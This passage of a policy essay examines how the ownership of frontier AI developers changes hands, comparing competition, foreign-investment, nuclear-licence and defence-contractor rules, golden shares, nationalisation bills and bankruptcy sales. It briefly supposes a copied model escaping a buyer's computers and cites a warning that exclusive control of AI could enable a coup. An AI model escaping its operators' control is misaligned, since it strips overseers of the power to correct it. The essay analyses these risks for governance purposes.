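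The same gap exists for the copied model when a company licenses it and also hires the developer's researchers. The gap closes once those researchers train a new frontier model at Pellworth, because Pellworth would then be a developer itself. Until then, if the copy escapes from Pellworth's computers, Larkfield could argue that the model was no longer Larkfield's, and Pellworth could argue that it had never trained a frontier model.

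Export controls don't have this problem, because they apply to the technology itself. If the Commerce Department restricted exports of the model, the restriction would bind whoever held it.

### What competition authorities ask

Companies planning a large merger or asset purchase in the United States must file with the FTC and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before closing. The agencies can sue to block a deal if it may substantially lessen competition. They would ask whether Pellworth might refuse to host Larkfield's rivals or raise prices for Larkfield's customers. They would have little reason to ask about the safety committee, because an owner's carelessness about safety does not necessarily reduce competition.

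An agency could argue that safety is a kind of quality, and that Larkfield would spend less on it if it no longer had to compete with Pellworth. But this argument would work only if the two companies were rivals. If Pellworth had never built a model, it could drop all of Larkfield's safeguards without weakening competition between them.

Hiring a company's staff can count as a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft had acquired a business by taking Inflection's team and know-how along with the licence. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition office also considered the deal a merger but found that it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. Neither decision depended on what happened to Inflection's public benefit duty.

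Competition authorities can punish a company that misleads them. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it would start linking them. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 but left the merger in place. The offence was giving false information, so a buyer that sincerely promised to keep a safety committee and later changed its mind would not have committed it.

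### Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open

A promise about access to a product is closer to what competition authorities examine. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, whose website hosts many other developers' models. Nvidia is paying $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026).

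Nvidia sells the chips that run many of these models, so it could gain by making the site work worse with other companies' chips. A competition authority that feared this could accept a binding commitment from Nvidia to treat all chips equally. Without one, developers who publish models on the site would have to rely on Nvidia's word and on any contracts they have.

When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose designs its competitors also use, it similarly promised to keep licensing the designs to everyone. The FTC was not persuaded and sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

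The European Commission was less worried in 2018, when Microsoft bought GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It reasoned that programmers would leave if Microsoft made the site less open. Microsoft had promised that GitHub would operate independently, but in 2025 it moved GitHub into one of its own AI divisions after GitHub's chief executive announced his departure. The site remained open to other companies' products, so Microsoft kept its promise of openness, which users could enforce by leaving, better than its promise of independence.

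### Foreign buyers, and China's objection to Manus

If Pellworth were foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could review its purchase of Larkfield. CFIUS considers whether a deal gives a foreign buyer control of an American business, or certain rights in a sensitive one, and whether this threatens national security. It can impose conditions, and the president can block the deal or order the buyer to sell. An American buyer under no foreign control does not face this review, even if it cares little about safety.

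CFIUS does not normally consider whether a buyer will keep a seller's promises to the public unless those promises also matter for security. For example, it might require Pellworth to store Larkfield's weights in the United States and let only approved staff copy them. A commitment that was voluntary before the sale would then bind the new owner, and breaking it could bring a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The committee would be much less likely to take an interest in a pledge to test for harmful medical advice.

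China used its own rules to block an American company from buying an AI developer. In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, which develops AI agents, for a reported price of more than $2 billion. Manus had started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and overseas investment. In April the country's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

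The case shows that moving a company's headquarters abroad may not free it from its original government's authority, especially if its founders and some of its research remain within that government's reach. China's stated concerns were technology and foreign investment, not how safely Meta would run Manus's agents. The order was also difficult to carry out fully, because returning the shares would not erase what Meta's engineers had learned.

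### Promises to the people who sell

Sellers sometimes ask buyers for promises. When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, DeepMind's founders got Google to agree to create an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members or any of the board's decisions. The founders later sought a legal structure that would give the laboratory more independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

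DeepMind's leaders reportedly also insisted that nobody use their technology for weapons or surveillance. Google published a similar promise for all its AI in 2018. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. Google removed the promise from its principles in February 2025. The public had no contract to enforce, and two of DeepMind's three founders still worked for Google, so they would have had to sue their own employer.

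DeepMind's hospital customers were in a stronger position. In 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the DeepMind team behind Streams, an app that helps doctors spot kidney injury, and an independent panel that reviewed the team's work ended. But the hospitals were parties to the contracts, so Google had to ask each of them to move to Google Health. Most agreed in 2019, but Yeovil District Hospital declined.

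A seller can write more into the agreement. Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 under terms that gave an independent board authority over the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter, in an analysis described by Fortune (2026), compare such boards with the guardians of AI companies. The Ben & Jerry's board decided in 2021 to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, but Unilever overrode it in 2022 by giving its Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. The directors sued but settled within months, and Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business.

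Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors' intervention backfired by producing the permanent sales they had tried to prevent. The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is imperfect because the Foundation and the trust can replace most or all of the directors who oversee the staff, a power Ben & Jerry's board did not have over Unilever's directors. The Ben & Jerry's case is closer to that of a developer that gives up this power in a sale and accepts a protected committee inside the buyer instead. The buyer would own the brand, the money and the right to sell the business again.

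### xAI changes its charter first

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. The company had dropped this status by 9 May 2024, but the change did not become widely known until CNBC reported it in August 2025. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, xAI no longer had a public benefit duty for the buyer to keep or remove.

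xAI dropped its public benefit duty almost two years before the sale, so the sale did not cause the change. Musk controlled xAI before and after the sale, and a founder with enough votes can usually drop such a duty without selling the company. Delaware made this easier in 2020, when it stopped requiring a two-thirds vote for a PBC to become an ordinary company. A simple majority is now enough unless the charter requires more. Under OpenAI's charter, the company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its public benefit provisions.

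### Suppliers can leave too

A new owner may also lose contracts that the seller depended on. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, had bought Cursor.

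Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, another programming tool. The OpenAI deal fell through the next month. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Within a few days, a start-up called Cognition bought the rest of the company, including the product its customers had signed up for.

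Suppliers may generally choose their customers, subject to their contracts and competition law. A supplier's terms often include safety rules, such as a ban on using its models to write malicious software. When the supplier withdraws, those terms stop applying to the product's future use, and the new owner decides which rules to set for its own model.

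## How other dual-use industries approve a new owner

Before a nuclear reactor changes hands, the US government decides whether the buyer can run it safely. The government can also take classified work away from a defence contractor with a foreign owner, and it chooses the company that manages Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. When one American company buys another that develops AI, competition authorities may examine the deal, but no official has to decide whether the buyer can run the developer safely.

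### Consent to transfer a nuclear licence

Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids anyone to transfer a nuclear licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The ban covers transfers made "voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly, through transfer of control". Buying a plant's parent company therefore requires consent, just as buying the plant does. Lenders who gained control through a rescue loan, as MPower's lenders did, would also need consent.

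The buyer must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) much the same information about its identity, skills and finances as a first-time applicant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of licenses*, the NRC notifies interested people, then decides whether the buyer is qualified to hold the licence and whether the transfer is otherwise lawful. If both are true, it "will approve" the transfer. It has no general power to reject a qualified buyer because it preferred the old owner.

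### How Davis-Besse changed hands

In March 2023 Vistra, a Texas power company, agreed to buy Energy Harbor, which owned three nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Direct and Indirect Transfer of Licenses* and *Issuance of Amendments Related to Order Approving Transfer of Licenses* (2024) give the timetable for the license transfers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 April 2023 | The companies apply for consent |
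| 22 May 2023 | The NRC publishes a notice; nobody comments or requests a hearing |
| 28 September 2023 | NRC staff approve the transfer, with conditions |
| 23 February 2024 | The companies report that they have every other approval they need |
| 1 March 2024 | The sale closes and the NRC amends the licences |

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* describes what the staff checked in those five and a half months. They first checked the companies' finances, because an owner that is short of cash may put off repairs. The companies supplied five-year forecasts for each plant, then repeated them with electricity prices 10% lower and with output 10% lower. Vistra also took over a promise to provide up to $400 million if Energy Harbor's plants needed it, for example during an unplanned shutdown. The staff confirmed that there was enough money to eventually dismantle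 the reactors, including a $61 million bond that covered a shortfall in one reactor's fund.

The staff then applied the foreign-ownership test. Brookfield, a Canadian investor, held about 10% of Vistra's parent company, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund held about 6%. The staff concluded that these small, passive holdings did not amount to foreign control. Qatar's fund had no seat on the board, and all the directors were American citizens.

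The technical review was easier because Vistra already ran a nuclear plant in Texas. Vistra expected to keep most of the staff at the three plants, including the licensed operators, who would report ultimately to its chief nuclear officer. According to the NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers*, a transfer usually changes ownership at the corporate level and leaves the plant's staff and procedures unchanged.

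As conditions of the approval, the companies had to give the NRC the names and citizenship of the directors and principal officers of four new holding companies at least five business days before closing. They also had to prove that the plants had insurance. A new licence condition requires Vistra's operating company to send the NRC a copy of any application to move large power facilities to its parent or an affiliate. The regulator would then have warning if the owner were stripping the company of the assets that pay for safety.

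Approval lapses if the sale does not close within a year, though the NRC can extend it. In June 2026 the NRC granted a second extension for a transfer at the South Texas Project, another nuclear plant.

Companies still buy and sell reactors even though they need consent. The NRC has reviewed more than 115 transfer applications since 1999, according to its *Reactor License Transfers*. In September 2026, it was considering an application covering four plants that Dominion Energy operates, because NextEra Energy wants to acquire Dominion in a merger, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC weighs indirect transfer of licenses in NextEra, Dominion proposed merger* (2026). The two companies signed their agreement in May and expect to close in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm Williams Mullen.

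But the financial test may not be very demanding. In 2008 the NRC approved the utility Entergy's plan to move six reactors into a new company with billions of dollars of debt. New York's utility regulator rejected the plan in 2010, largely because of the debt, and Entergy abandoned it.

### The new rule on foreign owners

Until July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not license a reactor for a company under foreign control, even if the owner came from a close ally. The ban ended a plan for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after the American partner withdrew, leaving only the French company EDF, according to K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026).

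In 2024 Congress relaxed the ban on foreign control of nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) added the change to the agency's regulations, effective 7 July 2026. Owners from 37 countries, including France, Japan and India, may now control an American reactor. Congress based the list on the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Turkey is a member but is excluded because of US sanctions on its defence procurement agency. The ban still applies in full to production facilities, such as plants that separate plutonium from used fuel.

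Even for an owner from a listed country, the NRC must find that the licence would not be "inimical" to national security or public safety. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* supports the new rule but points out that the NRC has never published a method for deciding this. A French buyer can therefore check whether France is listed but cannot predict how the NRC will weigh the French government's stake in the company. Critics of the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models also complained about unpublished standards.

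### How a contractor with a foreign owner keeps its secrets

A defence contractor with classified work must tell the government as soon as it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, and propose a way to protect the work. Officials then assess foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which exists if a foreign interest could direct the company in a way that exposes secrets or harms its classified contracts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* covers such power even if the foreign interest has not yet used it. The factors officials consider include any record of espionage or illegal technology transfers, the sensitivity of the information, and whether a foreign government owns part of the company.

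The company can normally keep its clearance while it negotiates a remedy, as long as nothing suggests that secrets are at risk. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises most cleared contractors, describes the remedies in its *Mitigation Agreements*. The more power the foreign owner has, the stricter the remedy.

| Remedy | Typical foreign owner | What the owner may decide | What the owner may not know or decide |
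|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Holds 10% and cannot elect a director | How to vote its shares | Sees no classified information; cannot hold a post that influences classified contracts |
| Security control agreement | Holds 25% and is entitled to a board seat | Business questions, through its director | Sees no classified information; directors and officers with clearances oversee the classified work |
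| Special security agreement | Controls the company | Business questions, but with a minority of the board | Same as above; the company may also need special permission to see the most sensitive secrets |
| Proxy agreement | Controls the company | Whether to approve a sale of major assets, a pledge of the stock, a merger, dissolution or a bankruptcy filing | Nearly everything else; it cannot make routine business visits |
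| Voting trust | Controls the company | Same as under a proxy agreement | Same as under a proxy agreement; the trustees also hold legal title to its stake |

Suppose Pellworth, the invented cloud company that wanted to buy Larkfield, is Canadian, and Larkfield has a classified contract to find flaws in military software. Under a special security agreement, Larkfield's board might have three DCSA-approved outside directors, two Larkfield officers with clearances, and two directors from Pellworth. Pellworth's directors could argue for releasing a commercial model, although the other five could outvote them. Pellworth's directors could not learn which flaws Larkfield had found for the military.

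Under a proxy agreement, three American citizens with no previous ties to either company would vote Pellworth's shares and sit on Larkfield's board. They could delay the commercial model without asking Pellworth, but they would need its approval to sell the company. Because the owner gives up so much control, foreign buyers generally prefer a special security agreement. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, runs its American subsidiary under one. A buyer can also put the classified work into a separate subsidiary and accept the restrictions only there.

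A proxy agreement resembles Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because in both, people with no financial stake in the company cast votes that would otherwise belong to investors. The main difference is that the government must approve proxy holders but not Anthropic's trustees. DCSA also meets with proxy holders at least once a year, and the agreement expires after five years.

Under the foreign-investment rules, the president can block the sale, but DCSA cannot. If the parties refuse a suitable remedy, DCSA moves to end the company's clearance. That threat is almost as effective as a veto when the company depends on classified contracts, but it would be much weaker against a frontier developer that earns most of its money from businesses and the public.

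In May 2026, the Department of Defense proposed a rule that would extend reviews of foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) beyond classified contracts, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner*. An AI developer that sells only unclassified services to the military might then have to disclose its foreign investors. An American owner with no foreign ties would still pass easily, even if it knew little about AI safety.

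### Notice before an arms maker is sold

American companies that make weapons or other military equipment must register with the State Department. Section 122.4 of its arms-export regulations requires a registered company to notify the department at least 60 days before any sale of the company to a foreign buyer. By comparison, California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the OpenAI Foundation can consent to a change of control.

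The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership and foreign control* defines foreign ownership as foreigners holding more than half of a company's voting stock. Foreign control can exist with much less, and the State Department presumes it when foreigners hold 25%, unless an American holds at least as many votes.

The company must also report any change in its owners, directors or senior officers within five days, even if the new owner is American. After a merger, it must list the export licences it still wants to use and amend its agreements with foreign partners. If it fails to amend an agreement within 60 days, that agreement becomes invalid, and the buyer could lose the right to share designs with a foreign factory.

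This section requires notice but not approval, so the State Department cannot stop a sale under it alone. The department can use the 60 days to raise objections with the committee that reviews foreign investments, or to warn the buyer that it might not approve future exports.

The Commerce Department's rule for dual-use goods, which would cover Larkfield's export licence, does not require notice of a sale. If the licence is transferred, the new holder needs the department's written approval, must be subject to American law and must take on every duty under the licence.

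### New managers at Los Alamos

The government owns the land, buildings, plutonium and weapon designs at Los Alamos, and pays a contractor to run the laboratory. Because none of this is for sale, the government does not have to approve a buyer. Specialists call this arrangement government-owned, contractor-operated.

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943. After a series of security and financial scandals, the Department of Energy decided in 2003 to let others compete for the contract. The winner, Los Alamos National Security, took over on 1 June 2006. The university had formed that company with Bechtel and two other engineering firms.

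The handover took about five months, which gave the incoming managers time to examine the laboratory before they became responsible for it. The department required them to offer jobs to nearly all the existing staff on similar terms, so most scientists continued the same projects under a new director, with a new employer and pension plan. The new contract also named the most important managers, whom the company could not replace without the government's agreement.

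The old contractor remained responsible for past failures. In October 2006 police on a drugs call found classified documents that a subcontractor's employee had taken to a trailer home. She had removed them after the new company took over, but the department mainly blamed weaknesses left by the university. It proposed to fine the university $3 million and the new company $300,000. In 2008 GAO found that the laboratory was addressing many of its security weaknesses but needed a long-term plan to sustain the improvements.

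In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground storage site in New Mexico. Investigators found that workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the nitrate salts in the waste. The accident contaminated the site and closed it for almost three years. The Department of Energy paid the company running Los Alamos only about a tenth of the maximum fee for that year and later declined to extend its contract.

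Another group, Triad National Security, took over on 1 November 2018. Its members are the nonprofit research organisation Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and, once again, the University of California. In 2023 the government cited Triad for four nuclear-safety incidents at Los Alamos in 2021.

Two changes of contractor did not end the safety problems, perhaps because most of the staff and the ageing buildings stayed. But weapons work continued, and the government never had to negotiate for the designs or worry that the outgoing company would sell them. The government cannot replace an AI developer's managers this way, because the developer owns its models' weights.

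### USEC and the cost of a public aim

In July 1998 the US government sold the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) to the public and received about $1.9 billion. USEC enriched uranium, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken much further, material for bombs. Congress barred foreign control of USEC and limited any one shareholder to 10% of the votes for the first three years.

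These rules governed who could own USEC, but the more serious problem was its commitment to act as the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. The purchases kept bomb material from people who might misuse it, but the uranium competed with the output of USEC's own plants, so as a private company USEC had a reason to buy as little of it as it could. Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers while officials were planning the sale, opposed the sale partly for this reason. In 1999 USEC threatened to stop serving as agent because it was losing money on the purchases.

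USEC had also promised the Treasury that it would keep both of its enrichment plants open until 2005. The agreement released USEC from this promise if its credit rating fell below investment grade. That happened in February 2000, so the promise lapsed when USEC was in financial trouble and the plants most needed protection. USEC stopped enriching uranium at its Ohio plant in May 2001.

USEC closed its other plant, in Kentucky, in 2013 and could not raise enough money to replace it with modern centrifuges. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. Its creditors exchanged about $530 million of debt for new notes and most of the stock, and the company emerged that September as Centrus Energy. The only commercial enrichment plant still running in the United States belonged to Urenco, a European company. The U.S. government interpreted its international agreements as barring it from using Urenco's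 uranium for weapons purposes.

Defenders of the sale can point out that the Russian programme was completed, having turned 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into reactor fuel by the end of 2013. A state-owned company would also have lost money, because USEC's plants were old and used enormous amounts of electricity, and demand for nuclear fuel fell after the Fukushima accident in 2011. But the government could have decided that keeping an American enrichment plant was worth the loss, while USEC's directors had no similar reason to keep paying for one. The Department of Energy eventually paid for much of the centrifuge work.

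### Which parts AI law has

| Part | Nuclear plant | Contractor with a foreign owner | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Yes, from the NRC | DCSA must accept a remedy if classified work is to continue | None under AI statutes; at OpenAI, the Foundation must consent |
| Fitness of the buyer | Skills, money and foreign ties | Foreign ties | No test of skill or safety |
| Continuity of staff | The NRC reviews it before the sale | Key officials need clearances | No requirement |
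| Conditions | Part of the order or licence | Part of an agreement that officials enforce | Possible in a settlement or a foreign-investment review |
| Power to refuse | Yes | DCSA can end the clearance | Only through competition law, foreign-investment law or a lawsuit |

AI law mostly gives officials information, and some of it, such as New York's ownership statements, comes after the sale. California's attorney general does get advance notice from OpenAI, but under an agreement with the company rather than a statute.

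Congress could copy section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act without licensing every model, by requiring consent before anyone gained control of a company that holds the weights of a frontier model. The law would cover a merger, a rescue loan or the lapse of a founder's special share, because control would pass in each case. To catch a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, it would also have to cover licences to copy the weights. It would still not keep the researchers in their jobs, whereas the NRC's relaxed view of most transfers depends on the plant's staff staying.

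Delay would be a serious objection to requiring such approval for AI developers. The NRC took more than five months to review an uncontested sale between two companies that already ran reactors. An AI developer running out of cash might not survive that long, and its safety staff would probably leave first. The law could allow a temporary owner under strict conditions, but officials would have to find one quickly.

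Officials could also use the power to punish a developer they disliked, which is a realistic worry after the government's dispute with Anthropic. The nuclear rules offer some protection. The NRC must approve a qualified buyer, and it published its reasons for approving Vistra with only the confidential figures removed.

A test of technical fitness might favour buyers that would reduce competition. Vistra could show that it was competent because it already ran a reactor, and the NRC has no power to review how such a sale affects competition. The companies best able to show that they can handle a frontier model safely are other frontier developers, the buyers competition authorities would most object to.

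## When the new owner is the state or a bankruptcy buyer

Ownership or control of a developer can change without a buyer and a willing seller agreeing on a price. A government can obtain shares or vetoes in return for its help, or take the company over by law. If a developer runs out of money, a bankruptcy court may approve a transfer of ownership on terms its shareholders would have rejected.

### Intel's silent shareholder

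In August 2025 the US government became one of the largest shareholders in the chip maker Intel by requiring shares in return for money it had already promised. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) says the Commerce Department would release about $8.9 billion for up to 433 million shares. The department must vote with Intel's board unless a proposal would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It gets no board seat and no right to inside information, according to a company statement in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

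Intel's board still runs the company, and its position is stronger because nearly a tenth of the votes now normally support it. A similar deal would have the same effect at OpenAI. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Sam Altman has floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving the government 5% of their equity. If OpenAI issued those shares on Intel's terms, investors would need about 95% of the remaining votes to remove a director against the wishes of the board and the Foundation, up from 90% now, assuming one vote per share.

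The government has more influence over Intel as a regulator than as a shareholder, but owning shares may make it a more lenient regulator. If the government held 5% of OpenAI, its stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in autumn 2026, and an official who suspended OpenAI's best model would reduce the value of that stake.

Nobody clearly oversees these investments as a whole. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 federal deals involving shares or rights to buy them, and cites analysts who say the legal authority for many of them is untested. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could find its deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

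### US Steel's golden share

A "golden share" gives its holder special powers without a matching claim on profits. The US government got one in US Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The government can appoint one director and veto certain decisions, such as closing or idling a plant, moving the headquarters, or cutting Nippon's promised $11 billion investment.

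President Trump personally holds the golden share in U.S. Steel, according to *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025). In the letter, he delegates the vetoes to one Commerce Department official and appoints another as the director. After he leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments will exercise the share's consent rights, according to S&P Global.

In September 2025 US Steel announced that its plant in Granite City, Illinois, would stop processing steel, then reversed the decision. The White House said it had intervened "with the threat" of using the golden share, Transport Topics (2025) reported. US Steel declined to discuss that claim, according to WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing Steel* (2025). If the White House's account is right, it stopped the plan without a formal veto, so there was no order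 for anyone to challenge.

A *Harvard Law Review* article, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, defends the golden share. It argues that a veto is more flexible than a fixed rule because the company can try to persuade the government not to use it. It also argues that a legal challenge would probably fail because courts cannot review the president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security.

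That legal basis requires a foreign buyer, so the president could not use it to get a golden share in Anthropic or OpenAI as they are now. He would need a new statute or the company's agreement, and at OpenAI the Foundation would probably also have to approve the share.

The choice of vetoes would matter a great deal. The vetoes over US Steel are mostly meant to keep production going. If an AI developer needed the president's consent to idle a data centre, it might also need his permission to pause for safety reasons. Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development.

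### Running a company without owning it

The government can also direct a company while leaving the shares in private hands. In September 2008 a federal agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies close to collapse. A statute passed that summer gave the agency the powers of their directors and shareholders. Shareholders could still trade their shares but could no longer vote on who ran the companies.

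In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency at will. This gives the president great influence over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies the agency controls as conservator, while the statute largely prevents courts from interfering with the agency's decisions. The rescue was meant to be temporary but has lasted more than 16 years.

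Congress could pass a similar law for a frontier developer that had lost control of its models. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies fill government orders first, does not let him replace a company's board.

### What the steel case forbids

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman tried to take control of the steel industry without a statute authorizing it. He ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

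The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorised the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in an opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes and decided against it, so Jackson placed Truman's order in the weakest category.

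A president who seized OpenAI simply because he considered it dangerous would face the same objection. He might look for an old statute that fits, such as the provision of the Selective Service Act that lets him take possession of a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The government would have to argue that a model is among the "articles or materials" the provision covers, and that Congress had authorised buying it exclusively for military use.

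Even with a statute, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property the government takes, which normally means its market value. The requirement also covers temporary seizures. After the government ran a coal mine during the Second World War, the Supreme Court made it pay the owner for $2,241.46 of operating losses. Anthropic was worth over $2 trillion when trading opened in November 2026. At that price, buying it out would cost more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

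### Proposals made in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released in June 2026, would avoid this cost by calling the transfer a tax. Companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI would issue new shares to the government until it held half of every class. Large companies with other businesses would first have to separate their AI business from the rest. Opponents would probably sue, arguing that the tax is an uncompensated taking. Courts seldom accept that argument against taxes, but they have never considered a tax quite like this one.

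A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of a consumer-finance agency in 2020, so the commissioners might end up answering to the president.

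Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors through a single Class T share. Read literally, the bill would create a second Class T share for the government. Neither holder would then have a majority of the class, so if they disagreed, the existing directors would probably stay in place. The trust could no longer replace a careless director on its own.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, says he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But the bill forbids the commission to vote in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. The commission could push for a pause at OpenAI or Anthropic individually, but a joint pause might be illegal.

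Other proposals differ in how much control they would give the public:

| Proposal | What the public would get |
|---|---|
| Altman's 5% stakes | A share of the profits; voting rights unclear |
| Sanders's bill | Half of each class of shares, with votes and board seats |
| Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed's plan | A majority of board seats, which the public would fill by appointment or election |
| Full nationalisation | Ownership and control |

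El-Sayed's plan in *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) would also make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up controlling interests in frontier AI. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to keep.

Roll Call (2026) reported that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027, but the Democrats who take over could reintroduce it. Trump might veto a bill that strong, but he does not oppose public stakes. He said in June that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people*. When TIME later asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government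 Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Would the public be safer?

The democratic argument for public control is that a few executives make decisions that could affect everyone, and voters cannot remove them. Sanders adds that the models are built on the public's writing and art. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks even a small non-voting public stake could make the industry more legitimate, because citizens would share its profits.

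There is also a security argument for state ownership. In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that private laboratories could not protect their most advanced models from foreign spies, and he expected the government to take a leading role. The government has better intelligence and more experience guarding secrets, but it could provide much of this help without owning the developer.

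The libertarian magazine Reason rejects the claim that using the public's work makes the public an owner. Its *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) also recalls that people once expected Facebook's dominance to last unless the government intervened, but young users left. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that every revolution in communications technology has prompted calls for political control. These are good reasons to doubt that the government would run AI companies well as businesses, but they are less reassuring about a dangerous AI release, which could cause harm before any customers left.

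The more serious objection is that public ownership would remove outside checks. States generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations without Congress's consent, so California might be unable to apply SB 53 to a nationalised OpenAI or sue it over another incident like the Hugging Face attack. Its managers could hardly refuse the Pentagon's terms and defend that refusal in court, as Anthropic did. A president who controlled the only frontier developer would also have exclusive access to powerful AI, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn could enable a coup.

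Errors might also take longer to correct. The Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics thought the first job weakened the second. Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An agency that owned an AI developer would have a similar conflict, and could classify evidence of its own mistakes.

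A publicly owned body can still be subject to a separate regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority belongs to the federal government, but it needs licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for its reactors. The Department of Energy, by contrast, mostly regulates nuclear safety at its weapons laboratories itself, and an independent board can only make recommendations. A law nationalising a developer could follow the Tennessee Valley Authority model by giving a separate regulator the power to stop the developer's work, and by letting states and injured people sue.

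### A sale through the bankruptcy court

Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company. If such a company failed, the public's shares would rank behind every creditor, and a bankruptcy judge might decide who got its models.

A company that files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code normally keeps its managers, who must preserve its value for creditors. Section 363 lets them sell the business at auction if the judge finds that there is a sound reason for the sale and that the process is fair. Shareholders usually don't vote. The judge can approve the sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the assets, and many courts interpret this to cover lawsuits that might otherwise be brought against the buyer. The people with those claims seek a share of the sale money instead, and often recover only a fraction of what they are owed.

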